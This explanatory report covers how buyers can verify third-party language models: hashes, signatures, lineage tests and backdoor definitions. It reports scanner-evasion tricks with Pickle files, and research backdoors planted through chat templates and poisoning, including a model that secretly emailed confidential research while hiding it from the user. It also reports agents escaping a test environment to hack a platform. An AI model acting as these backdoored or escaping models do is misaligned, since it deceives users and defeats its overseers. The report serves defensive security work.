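# Assuring the integrity of third-party AI models: backdoor detection, pre-deployment validation and update disclosure

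## What a model buyer receives and what integrity means

For most business buyers, an AI model means a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that its maker set by training. Few organisations train such a model. They buy one or, more often, a product that contains one, and they rarely see how it was trained. For a buyer, assuring the integrity of a third-party model means finding out where it came from, whether somebody planted hidden behaviour in it, and whether it will change after the contract begins.

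Many suppliers now build on open-weight models. Anyone may download the weights of these models, but their makers usually keep the training data and training code secret. According to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, a Capgemini survey found that nearly 6 in 10 senior executives at large companies plan to use more of them over the next year, partly because of the soaring cost of AI. A customer who buys a product built on such a model depends on the model's maker, with which it has no contract.

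### The parts of a delivered model

A model buyer receives a bundle, of which the weights are the largest part. The weights work on numbers, so the bundle also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces called tokens and gives each piece a number. A chat template arranges the conversation (standing instructions, the user's messages and earlier replies) into a single sequence, in the format used in the model's training. The template is a small program, though users generally treat it as formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this program runs on every request, before the model processes anything the user wrote, and that it can contain conditions, such as adding an instruction if the message includes a particular phrase.

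Some model file formats allow a file to run code when it is loaded into memory. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes researchers at the security firm F5 Labs, who single out Pickle, a format that developers have often used to distribute models and attackers have used to hide malicious programs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that seven other national agencies co-sealed, says an attacker can also put malicious code in a script that runs after installation or in the step that prepares inputs.

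The supplier usually adds a system prompt and filters to this package. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language placed ahead of the user's text, and the filters are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. All of these parts can change what the product writes, so a supplier that truthfully answers "nobody has touched the weights" has left five other parts unaddressed.

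### Buying a file and buying access

A buyer can get a model as a file to run on its own machines, or as access over an API (application programming interface), where the buyer sends text to a model on someone else's computers and receives text back. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper and said that some companies control your interaction with it, while others let you take it home and do what you like.

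When a buyer has a copy of a model's weights, the weights stay fixed until the buyer replaces them. An opinion piece in Entrepreneur, *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything*, argues for open weights on this basis. It concedes that outputs may still vary with the prompts, the serving software and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware). The buyer also controls these factors.

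Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, reported on by Help Net Security, that open-weight models often come as bare files, while closed models frequently come with guardrails and monitoring run by the provider. An organisation that hosts an open-weight model has more control over it but may have to supply these safeguards itself. When a buyer uses a model through an API, the provider usually maintains the safeguards, but it also controls the update schedule and doesn't let the buyer see the weights. Neither arrangement is inherently safer, but each requires the buyer to check different things.

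### An insurer and four parties

Many purchases involve both a model file and an API. Suppose an insurer buys an assistant that summarises claim files for its claims handlers. One company, the developer, trained a general-purpose base model and published its weights. The supplier downloaded them, fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on a smaller set of sample claims, and sells the result. A third company, the host, runs it in its cloud. The supplier received the model as a file, but the insurer, who is the buyer, uses it through an API. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observes that several organisations often share the work of collecting data, training, deploying and building the application.

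Somebody could alter the insurer's assistant at five points, and the insurer has the least control over the earliest, pretraining. This is the long first stage of training, for which developers collect text from all over the web. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to attack it. When a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses, an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The supplier can do little about this, and the insurer can do nothing.

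Fine-tuning is a more immediate concern for the buyer, and it can be subverted cheaply. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten poisoned training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight model reliably write code with a vulnerability that let attackers run their own commands. This was a single experiment on code, known here only from a press account, and it did not test how few examples would corrupt a claims summary. Still, cost seems unlikely to stop an employee of the supplier, or anyone who could slip documents into the sample claims.

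Someone else may have repackaged the model between the developer's release and the supplier's download. Fogel and colleagues explain that developers typically publish weights at full precision and leave community members to make the compressed files that people deploy. GGUF is the dominant format for these files. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, held over 1.8 million GGUF files across roughly 180,000 repositories. Downloaders tend to take a high download count as a sign of safety. If the supplier started from one of these copies, the repackager is a fifth party in the assistant's history, and the insurer's contract probably does not mention it.

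Whoever serves the model chooses its template, system prompt and filters, and could send some requests to a smaller, cheaper model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that third-party services introduce risks from their own suppliers and from other tenants on shared machines, and that customers and providers are often unclear about who is responsible for what.

Finally, the buyer receives updates, in which the supplier may fine-tune the model again, edit the system prompt, or replace the base model. Cybernews reports that the software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones. Such a change can be legitimate, but whether the customer is told about it depends on the contract.

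### Three questions about integrity

A model has integrity if it is what its supplier says it is, has no undisclosed planted behaviour, and changes only as its supplier discloses. For a buyer this comes down to three questions:

- Is this the model the supplier described?
- Does it contain planted behaviour?
- Does it stay the same?

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. The usual check on a downloaded file compares a short fingerprint of the file (a hash) with the one its publisher posted. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that a match verifies the file only against its source and does not detect changes made before publication. If the developer's original already contained planted behaviour, the insurer's supplier would have a copy that passed the check and contained the same behaviour. A model with no planted behaviour can also be misdescribed,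 as happens when a supplier quietly uses a cheaper base model than it advertised. Both properties can also change over time, so an assistant that was genuine and free of planted behaviour in March may have lost both by June.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a topic or a date. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would become suspicious. Poisoning is tampering with training data or weights to change what a model does. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and researchers normally measure it on inputs that contain the trigger. The exact definition of "backdoor" is disputed, and a later section covers the hard cases.

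Security researchers also use "integrity" more broadly than a buyer needs to. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any attack that makes a system misperform in the way the attacker wants. That includes prompt injection, such as when a claimant hides an instruction in a repair invoice and the assistant follows it. The insurer should worry about this, but the model is still exactly as the supplier delivered it, so the attack is evidence of a weakness in the model rather than of tampering.

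### Quality, safety and ordinary IT security

A model can perform well and still contain a backdoor, though buyers often assume that good performance means nothing is wrong. Fogel and colleagues showed this by altering only the chat template, not the weights. The eighteen models they tested showed no measurable loss of quality on ordinary inputs. When the trigger was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and in a separate test the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face.

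If the insurer's assistant had the same accuracy figures, for example, and the trigger appeared in one claim out of 10,000, average accuracy would drop by 0.0075 percentage points, which nobody would notice. An acceptance test on 500 randomly chosen claims would have about a 95% chance of containing no triggered claim. The assistant would pass because its overall quality is good enough, even though it is compromised.

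A model can also have integrity and still be unsafe. ITPro's *The risks of open source AI models* reports that early in 2025 the networking company Cisco put 50 harmful requests to DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, and the model blocked none of them. The flaw Cisco reported was in the model itself, so a buyer with a perfect copy of R1, and a signature to prove it, would have received the model it was promised but would still have had an unsafe model.

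Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* describes a public safety ranking, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which scores models on both harmful and legitimate requests. A good score for the base model is useful to the insurer, but it does not establish that the supplier's product contains that model or is as safe. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without reducing its task performance. A supplier could disclose every such change, and so preserve the model's integrity, but still make the model less safe.

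In the third case, the model is genuine but the server hosting it is breached. Suppose an intruder gets into the host's cloud and copies a year of claim files. This is a disaster for the insurer, but its assistant is still the right model, with nothing planted in it. Such breaches do happen. Cybernews reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts models. This case is closer to an integrity failure than the other two, because an intruder who can read files can sometimes replace them. A breach is therefore a good reason to check the model again, though it is not in itself evidence that anyone changed it.

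### Four levels of access

How well a buyer can answer the three questions depends on the access the supplier gives it. With documents only, the insurer can read what others wrote about the model, such as a description of its training, test reports and perhaps an AI bill of materials (a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a product). With access to text outputs, the insurer can send the model inputs and read its replies.

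Some APIs also return token probabilities. At each step, a language model computes how likely every possible next token is. Two models may both write "covered" after "this claim is", one with a probability of 93% and the other with 61%, so a buyer who sees the probabilities can detect a difference that the text doesn't show. A buyer who has the weights can also inspect the file and watch the model's internal activity as it runs.

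Auditors call these levels black-box access (seeing only outputs), white-box access (seeing the weights and internal activity) and grey-box access (various things in between). These terms are used loosely, so a buyer does better to ask for the specific items. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), for example, applies "grey-box" to what it calls "outcome access". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats documents, source code and training data as a separate "outside-the-box" kind of access. This distinction is right for buyers too, because anyone can hold all the weights of an open-weight model and know almost nothing about its training data.

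Two 2024 papers differ on how much a model's outputs alone are worth to an auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, which documents cannot. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that a rigorous audit needs more, because unusual failures are hard to find by querying and many evaluation techniques need weights or internal activity. The two positions are compatible, but the second is stronger on planted behaviour, since a backdoor is an unusual failure that somebody designed to be hard to find. Microsoft and NVIDIA, quoted by Help Net Security, also reject behavioural testing as a way to establish a model's identity: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

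| Access | Is this the model the supplier described? | Does it contain planted behaviour? | Does it stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Gives a claim to test, no proof | Shows whether the supplier looked, and how | Shows what the supplier promises |
| Text outputs | Can expose a crude substitution | Only if a test happens to hit the trigger | Repeated tests can reveal larger changes |
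| Outputs with token probabilities | Allows a finer comparison with a reference copy | Little more than text outputs | Repeated tests can reveal smaller changes |
| Weights | Signatures and lineage tests become possible | Scanning becomes possible, without certainty | Any change to the file is detectable |

The insurer will usually have the documents and the text outputs, and must negotiate for anything more. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that outsiders often get only API access, at the developer's discretion. The insurer's supplier downloaded the base model and can do every check in the bottom row, so the insurer can at least ask for the results. Even if a supplier hands over the weights, the insurer would still need some reason to believe that the host is running those weights and not others.

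## Where a model came from: file integrity and lineage

A supplier that names the model inside its product is claiming that its file is a true copy of what the publisher released and that the finished product descends from that model. Hashes and digital signatures can settle the first claim almost completely. Checking the second usually requires statistical methods, which have an error rate. The insurer needs both checks because its supplier could have a perfect copy of the wrong base model.

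### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. The usual choice, SHA-256, gives 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Even an edit that small changes the file's hash.

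The recipient still needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash. If the supplier downloads the weights and the hash from the same web page, an intruder who replaced one could have replaced the other. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. Only the private key can create a signature that the public key will verify.

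A model usually consists of many files, so signing tools treat them as a set. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a tool called Model Signing that works roughly as follows:

1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the tokenizer and the settings.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature with the model.
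4. The recipient verifies the signature, which confirms that the manifest came from the publisher and that nobody has edited it.
5. The recipient hashes its own copy of each file and compares the results with the manifest. The check fails if a file has changed or gone missing, or if somebody has added one.

Private keys are a weak point because publishers can lose them or have them stolen. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF tool, removes the need to keep one. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key for a few minutes. The publisher signs with that key, and the software then discards it. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed.

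With Sigstore, the recipient checks the name of the signing account and must already know which account to expect. An impostor can produce a valid signature under its own name, so knowing that a signature is valid means little without knowing whose it is.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wants to protect the records about model files as well as the files themselves. Its paper *Signing ML Artifacts* presents model signing as a basis for trust between model producers and consumers, and as a step towards tamper-proof metadata. A publisher could sign a statement that names the base model it started from, lists the datasets it used and gives its test results. Nobody could then alter the statement unnoticed, and the publisher could hardly deny having made it, but the signature would not show that the statement was true.

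### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature, like a hash, cannot reveal tampering that took place before the publisher signed the file.

NVIDIA signs each model in its NIM line (models packaged with the software that runs them) so that customers can detect unauthorised modifications before deployment. It also says it audits models so that they arrive without tampering or unexpected behaviour. Customers can check the signature themselves, but they have to rely on NVIDIA's audits for assurance that the model had no unexpected behaviour when it was signed.

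The original signature also doesn't cover legitimate changes to a model. When the insurer's supplier fine-tunes the base model, it produces new weights that the developer never signed. Compressing a model has the same effect, so the developer's signature does not cover the community-made GGUF files that many people download. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's Nemotron models further to make them harder to misuse. The resulting models may well be safer than the originals, but they are different files and need their own signatures.

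A careful supplier would therefore verify the developer's signature before starting work, record the hash of the model it started from, and sign the finished product. The insurer would then have good evidence for the download and the delivery, but would have to rely on the supplier's word for the fine-tuning in between.

It is hard to quantify how common signing is in 2026. NVIDIA signs the whole NIM line, but Microsoft and NVIDIA evidently expect buyers to keep encountering unsigned models. In joint advice published in October 2026, they recommend recording the integrity of such models as an open risk, according to Help Net Security. The insurer should not treat a missing signature as a sign of tampering, but somebody must then establish the file's origin in another way.

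### Files that run code and names that change hands

A model file can run malicious code on the computer that opens it, whatever the model has learned. Pickle, the format that F5 Labs singled out, is Python's built-in way of saving objects. It stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include function calls. Ordinary model files use such calls to reassemble their arrays of weights, but an attacker can add one that runs an operating-system command. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt, and with the permissions of whoever opened the file. On the host's servers, those permissions might include access to the insurer's claim files.

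Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. The file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends non-executable formats, along with loader settings that accept only weights, and says that they rarely have significant downsides compared with conventional methods.

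Safetensors protects the computer but not the model's behaviour, since it stores poisoned weights like any other numbers. Some models also come with Python files that a user has to run to make the model work. The Australian guidance also warns that attackers can split up malware and hide it in a model's weights or metadata, which antivirus software may not scan. In a Safetensors file, the pieces do nothing until another program reassembles them, so the buyer has a reason to examine any program that came with the weights.

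Platforms that share models scan uploads for malicious code. A scanner may, for example, check the functions that a Pickle file would call against a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can evade this check by using a function that isn't on the list, or by exploiting differences between how the scanner and the loader read the file. The loader carries out Pickle instructions in order, so a file deliberately broken near the end will run its opening commands before the loader reports an error. A scanner that expects a well-formed file may fail to analyse it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites research from 2025 in which malicious model files kept appearing on popular platforms without triggering the security checks. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security advise against treating a repository's scan as a guarantee.

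An intact file may still contain the wrong model, because software usually fetches a model by name, in the form "owner/model". In 2023 the French company Mithril Security uploaded a doctored model under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the research group EleutherAI. A correct name can also pass to a new owner. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed in September 2025 that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, another person could register the same name and publish a different model at the old address. They found that model catalogues at Google and Microsoft still pointed to abandoned names.

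The supplier can avoid both problems by fixing its download to one exact revision, which has its own hash, and by checking who signed it. Its engineers should do the same in automated scripts, which will otherwise download whatever is currently at the address.

### Why the base model matters

File checks cannot help the insurer if the supplier does not name the base model or names the wrong one. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool, launched its Composer 2 model without naming the base model. A user soon found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi, but said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model. The user found the link to Kimi only because Cursor had left the identifier visible, and a more careful company would have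 removed it.

Building on someone else's model is normal, and Cursor's omission is not evidence that anything was wrong with the product. But a buyer who doesn't know the base model can't look up its safety tests or licence, and won't know when a flaw reported by researchers might affect the product.

Such flaws can outlast further training. In *Models don't have passports*, a study by Cisco and the firm VAIL, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which deliberately built backdoors survived fine-tuning or passed from one model to another. They conclude that a new label or another round of training does not prove that a model is independent of an earlier one, but they do not claim that every trait survives every change.

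The same paper defines "model provenance" narrowly, as the verifiable derivation history of a model's trained weights, which is close to what others call lineage. Derivation includes fine-tuning, merging, compression and formal distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. A shared tokenizer, shared training data or similar behaviour does not count by itself. Training on text that another model wrote does not count either, even though the new model again learns from an older one's outputs. Under this definition, a supplier could answer "no" to a question about derivation and still have built its product largely from another model's writing, so the insurer should ask about both derivation and training on model-written text.

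### Testing for shared ancestry from the weights

A model trained from scratch starts from its own random weights, and any model fine-tuned from it inherits that starting point. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this to test whether two models were trained from separate random starting points.

It is hard to know how much similarity between two models would arise by chance, but shuffled copies of one model provide an estimate. Each layer of a neural network contains many computing units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone shuffles the units and moves their connections with them, the network computes exactly what it did before. When two models started independently, the seventeenth unit in one has no special relation to the seventeenth unit in the other, so a shuffled copy of the first model should be about as similar to the second as the unshuffled version is. When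 one model descends from the other, the units still line up, and shuffling destroys the match.

In a simplified form, the test runs like this. The tester measures the similarity between the two models, makes T shuffled copies of one of them, and measures the similarity again for each copy. If k of the copies are at least as similar as the original, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

If none of 999 copies is as similar to the other model as the original is, p is 1/1,000. If the two models were independent, a result this extreme would occur in at most one in a thousand tests. The tester can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

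The researchers tested all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when one model in a pair had undergone long fine-tuning. The p-values are also valid regardless of the training data, so two models trained separately on the same web pages should not be flagged as related more often than any other unrelated pair.

A dishonest supplier could easily defeat this version by shuffling the model's units before delivery, which hides the match without changing the model's behaviour. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a separate test for such adversaries, which first pairs up the units by their activity. This test also works when the architecture has changed, and it can identify individual parts that two models share, such as layers that a developer has transplanted into a new design. Unlike the first version, it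 does not give an exact p-value. It reliably distinguished related models from unrelated ones in the experiments, but its false-alarm rate is supported only by those experiments, not by a proof.

Neither version should detect distillation into a new "student" model. If the student is initialized with fresh random weights, the two models started independently, and a weights test that reports independence is correct. Chang and colleagues would still count the student as a descendant. An insurer that commissions a lineage test needs to specify which of these relationships it wants to detect.

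### Testing for ancestry from outputs

A weights test requires both sets of weights. The insurer could download the suspected base model, but it can only query the assistant, and it probably lacks the staff to run the test. It can't identify the model by asking the assistant, because the answer depends on the training examples and the system prompt.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a procedure that uses only model outputs. The tester sends many short random prompts to the suspect model and the candidate parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. Any two competent models often agree, so the tester repeats the count with unrelated models as controls. A standard statistical test then shows whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more than with the controls.

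Suppose the insurer's assistant matches the named base model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 480. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. If the counts were 500 and 480, the insurer would have no evidence that the assistant descends from the base model, but it would not have disproved descent.

On more than 600 models, Nikolic and colleagues reported a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%, so 5–10% of the relationships they flagged were false and they missed 10–20% of the real ones. That is accurate enough to justify raising a flagged relationship with a supplier, but not accusing the supplier of fraud. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

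A commercial product's system prompt and filters change its outputs, so the insurer would ideally get the supplier to expose the model without them. If the control models include no close relative of the candidate, the test may flag the candidate as the parent when the two models are siblings. Similarity is also symmetrical, so the tester needs other evidence, such as release dates, to say which model came first.

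### What Cisco found about Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues tested how much of a model's ancestry remains visible after another company trains it further and renames it. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because its documentation is unusually informative. Some Nemotron models started from Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, some from Meta's Llama, and some from weights NVIDIA trained itself.

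The study used two kinds of fingerprint. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit computed a similarity score from five measurements of the weights, across a catalogue of 184 models. VAIL ran 1,159 models on fixed inputs, recorded the raw scores each model gave to possible next tokens, and reduced these to a list of numbers for comparison. The paper calls the VAIL fingerprint behavioural, but a customer who sees only finished text could not compute it.

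For each Nemotron model, the researchers then counted how many of its nearest neighbours in the catalogue (15 for Cisco, 100 for VAIL) were Qwen models. Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue and 14.9% of VAIL's, so a higher share among the neighbours suggests a connection to Qwen.

| Documented base of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco (range) | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL (range) |
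|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |

The models with a documented Qwen base had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected from the catalogue under Cisco's method, and 1.89 times as many under VAIL's. Both methods put the three groups in the expected order. To test whether chance could explain the order, the researchers randomly reassigned the group labels 100,000 times. Going by their reported p-values, at most one shuffle gave a result as strong as the real labels did. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, showed no excess of Qwen neighbours under either method.

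This is good evidence about groups of models, but the ranges show that the neighbour count could establish little about a single product. Under Cisco's method, the models with a Qwen base and those with NVIDIA's own base cover the same range, from 7% to 33%. Under VAIL's method, at least one model documented as built from Qwen had no Qwen models among its hundred nearest neighbours. The measure probably understates the connection, because another model that NVIDIA built from Qwen counts as an NVIDIA model. Comparing a model directly with one suspected parent might work better, but the study did not test that.

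The methods give different results for the models that NVIDIA trained from its own weights. These models' share of Qwen neighbours is at the catalogue average with Cisco's fingerprints and clearly above it with VAIL's. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, so these models may have learned some of Qwen's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. Chang and colleagues raise this kind of explanation but say that they cannot separate it from differences between the catalogues and the methods. Both companies were also testing their own tools, against labels from NVIDIA's documentation. The study therefore shows that fingerprint results are consistent with honest disclosures, but it does not show how often they would detect a false one.

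A model's brand name reveals little about its lineage. AceReason-Nemotron-7B, one of the models in the study, carries NVIDIA's name. But according to NVIDIA's documentation, it started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had built on a Qwen model. An organisation that bars Chinese models based on the publisher would let this one in.

Whether the insurer should worry depends on what the rule is for. Chang and colleagues argue that concerns about a foreign company reading data or cutting off service depend on who hosts and updates the model, and the original publisher may have no access to a locally hosted copy. Concerns about inherited behaviour depend on lineage and training data. If the insurer's board asks whether the assistant is "Chinese", its security staff should find out which concern the board has in mind, because each requires different evidence.

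### AI bills of materials and reproducible builds

Lineage tests work best with a specific claim to check, and an AI bill of materials provides one. Software companies use bills of materials to list the components in a program, so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats now also cover AI. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has fields for a model's training, limitations and safety assessment, and for the datasets used to build it. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can include a model card (a short document on a model's design, test results and intended uses) and a list of the components the model was derived from.

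Chang and colleagues suggest recording more than the base model and major datasets. Their list includes merges, the models that generated synthetic data, the teacher and reward models that guided training, licences, and anyone who keeps access to the model or can update it after deployment. The insurer's assistant might have entries like these:

| Entry | What the supplier might record | How someone could check it |
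|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and hash of the developer's release | Compare the hash with the developer's signature, then run a lineage test on the finished weights |
| Later changes | Fine-tuning on sample claims, then compression | Repeat the steps from the same inputs |
| Data | Source and number of the sample claims | Inspect the supplier's records |
| Other models | A larger model that wrote practice summaries | Ask for generation logs; similar outputs are only a hint |
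| Control after delivery | The host, and who can install updates | Read the contracts and the host's access records |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require a bill of materials for the AI as well as for the ordinary software. This is sensible, but the supplier writes the document. An outsider can test many of its entries but is much less likely to notice an omission, such as a second model that contributed training examples.

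A reproducible build would replace some of that trust with a check. The developer releases the ingredients and the instructions, and the user builds the model from them and compares the hash of the result with the published one. If the hashes match, the developer's file came from the listed ingredients.

Repeating the training is rarely a practical way to check a large language model. Few buyers could afford it, and most developers of open-weight models don't release their data. Even with the data, the result might not match exactly. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the many processors that share a training run don't always finish in the same order. After billions of steps the two files would differ, and comparing their hashes would not show whether the cause was harmless rounding or tampering.

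Repeating smaller steps is more promising. Compression usually involves no randomness, so the insurer's supplier could run the developer's signed weights through the same version of the conversion tool that a community member claims to have used, then compare the hashes. Better still, it could use its own converted file instead of the community member's. Fine-tuning is harder to verify than compression. An auditor with the supplier's data and settings could repeat it at modest cost and check that the two models are nearly the same, but a small planted change could pass that check.

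### Provenance before behaviour

A Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, the first of a planned series, sorts the risks of open-weight models into five categories and 30 types. For tampered models, Help Net Security quotes its advice to "establish provenance before behavior", with a signature check to confirm that the file received is the file published. Scovetta (2026) announced the paper on 16 October 2026 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and it is available on GitHub.

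The argument for this order is that no amount of behavioural testing can establish what a file is, which is literally true. Suppose a tester sends a million prompts to a model and every reply matches the reference copy's. A different model could give the same million replies and still differ from the reference on other prompts, and an attacker can build one on purpose. If the backdoor's trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possibilities. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take more than 300,000 years, while a hash comparison shows within minutes whether the file matches the reference copy.

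The claim would be too strong if applied to ancestry, because the output tests described above do provide evidence of where a model came from. A model broadly resembles the one it descends from, and a sample of prompts can detect that resemblance. A sample cannot confirm that two models are identical, which is a much stricter condition. But if the assistant and the reference copy give clearly different replies under the same settings, something about the assistant has changed.

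Another reason to start with provenance is that test results apply only to the file that was tested. In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for assessing and reducing the risks of AI models, which builds on the same classification of risks as the October paper. If the insurer's supplier runs those tests and sends the report, the insurer needs to know that the tested model is the one in the product. Including the model's hash in the report makes it possible to check. Without the hash, the insurer could not tell if the supplier had, perhaps unknowingly, tested one version in April and shipped another in May.

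Provenance checks are less useful when the original developer is the threat. If the developer of the insurer's base model had planted a behaviour during training, the file checks would still pass, a lineage test would correctly identify the developer's model as the parent, and the supplier's bill of materials could be entirely accurate. These results could even do harm if they led the insurer's staff to skip behavioural tests.

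Once somebody discovered the problem, a clear record would still help every company with the developer's model in its products find out that it was affected, and investigators would know whose training process to examine. Before then, the insurer has to judge the developer on other grounds, often with little information. F5 Labs' researchers made this point about Chinese open-weight models. Besides the usual secrecy about training data, they noted that nobody guarantees the integrity of the training process, and that somebody may have fine-tuned the model for reasons outsiders cannot see. They added that Falcon, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which come from developers outside China, also have security limitations.

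## What counts as a backdoor and how one gets into a model

Before the insurer can look for planted behaviour in its assistant, it needs to decide what counts as a backdoor. Security reports use the word for several different problems, and a supplier who denies having a backdoor may be using a narrower definition than the buyer.

### The three parts of a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that a trigger activates, while the model otherwise behaves normally. For example, a dishonest employee of the insurer's supplier might train the assistant to leave signs of fraud out of its summary whenever a claim file contains a certain reference number. The assistant would summarise all other claims as well as before.

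Some published definitions are narrower. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats backdoor attacks as a type of data poisoning, which excludes tampering that never touches the training data, such as the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues tested. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers any way of implanting the behaviour but describes the trigger as a phrase. Hughes and colleagues built roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, and one of their backdoors responds to a person instead. A buyer should use the wider meaning because the harm is the same however the backdoor was implanted and whatever triggers it.

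Souly and colleagues measure how well a backdoor meets the second and third conditions by combining the attack success rate with two other scores. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs that contain something like the trigger, such as the employee's reference number with one digit changed. A backdoor that scores highly on all three is reliable and hard to set off by accident.

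The third condition holds only approximately. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoors barely affected performance on ordinary tasks, but some of the models' scores on truthfulness tests changed a great deal, and it became easier to get the models to break their safety rules. Requiring perfectly normal behaviour would exclude some of these models, so it makes more sense to require only that a model seem normal to its users.

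### Triggers without a special word

A trigger can be an ordinary topic or name rather than a secret password. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to write negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up, and an ordinary question about the person's company was enough to activate the behaviour. They trained another set of models on prompts with phrases such as "POTUS Joe", then tested them with "Joe Biden". That phrase never appeared in the training data, so searching the data for the exact trigger would have found nothing.

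A topic can also be a trigger. *The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes training a very small model to react to confidential drug research. When a user pasted in such research and asked for help, the model tried to email it to an outside address (the email tool was a dummy), then gave a helpful answer that didn't mention the email. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the trigger was a request to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Five fine-tuned models added a malicious payload to every such change and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. Kaplan's employer and AISLE both have a commercial interest in the threat because they sell security products, but their results agree with those of Hughes and colleagues.

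A backdoor's trigger can be a property of the input other than its wording. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an experiment in which the trigger was the input's length, which content filters do not inspect.

All of these cases meet the definition. Unlike secret phrases, topics and names come up in normal work, so a buyer's tests are more likely to include them. Suppose the assistant favours one repair firm, which appears in one claim out of 200. A test on 500 randomly chosen claims would have about a 92% chance of including that firm. The insurer might still miss the problem, because a slightly generous summary looks like any other summary. To catch it, the insurer would have to run the same claim twice with different firms' names and compare the results.

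### Censorship, fingerprints and accidents

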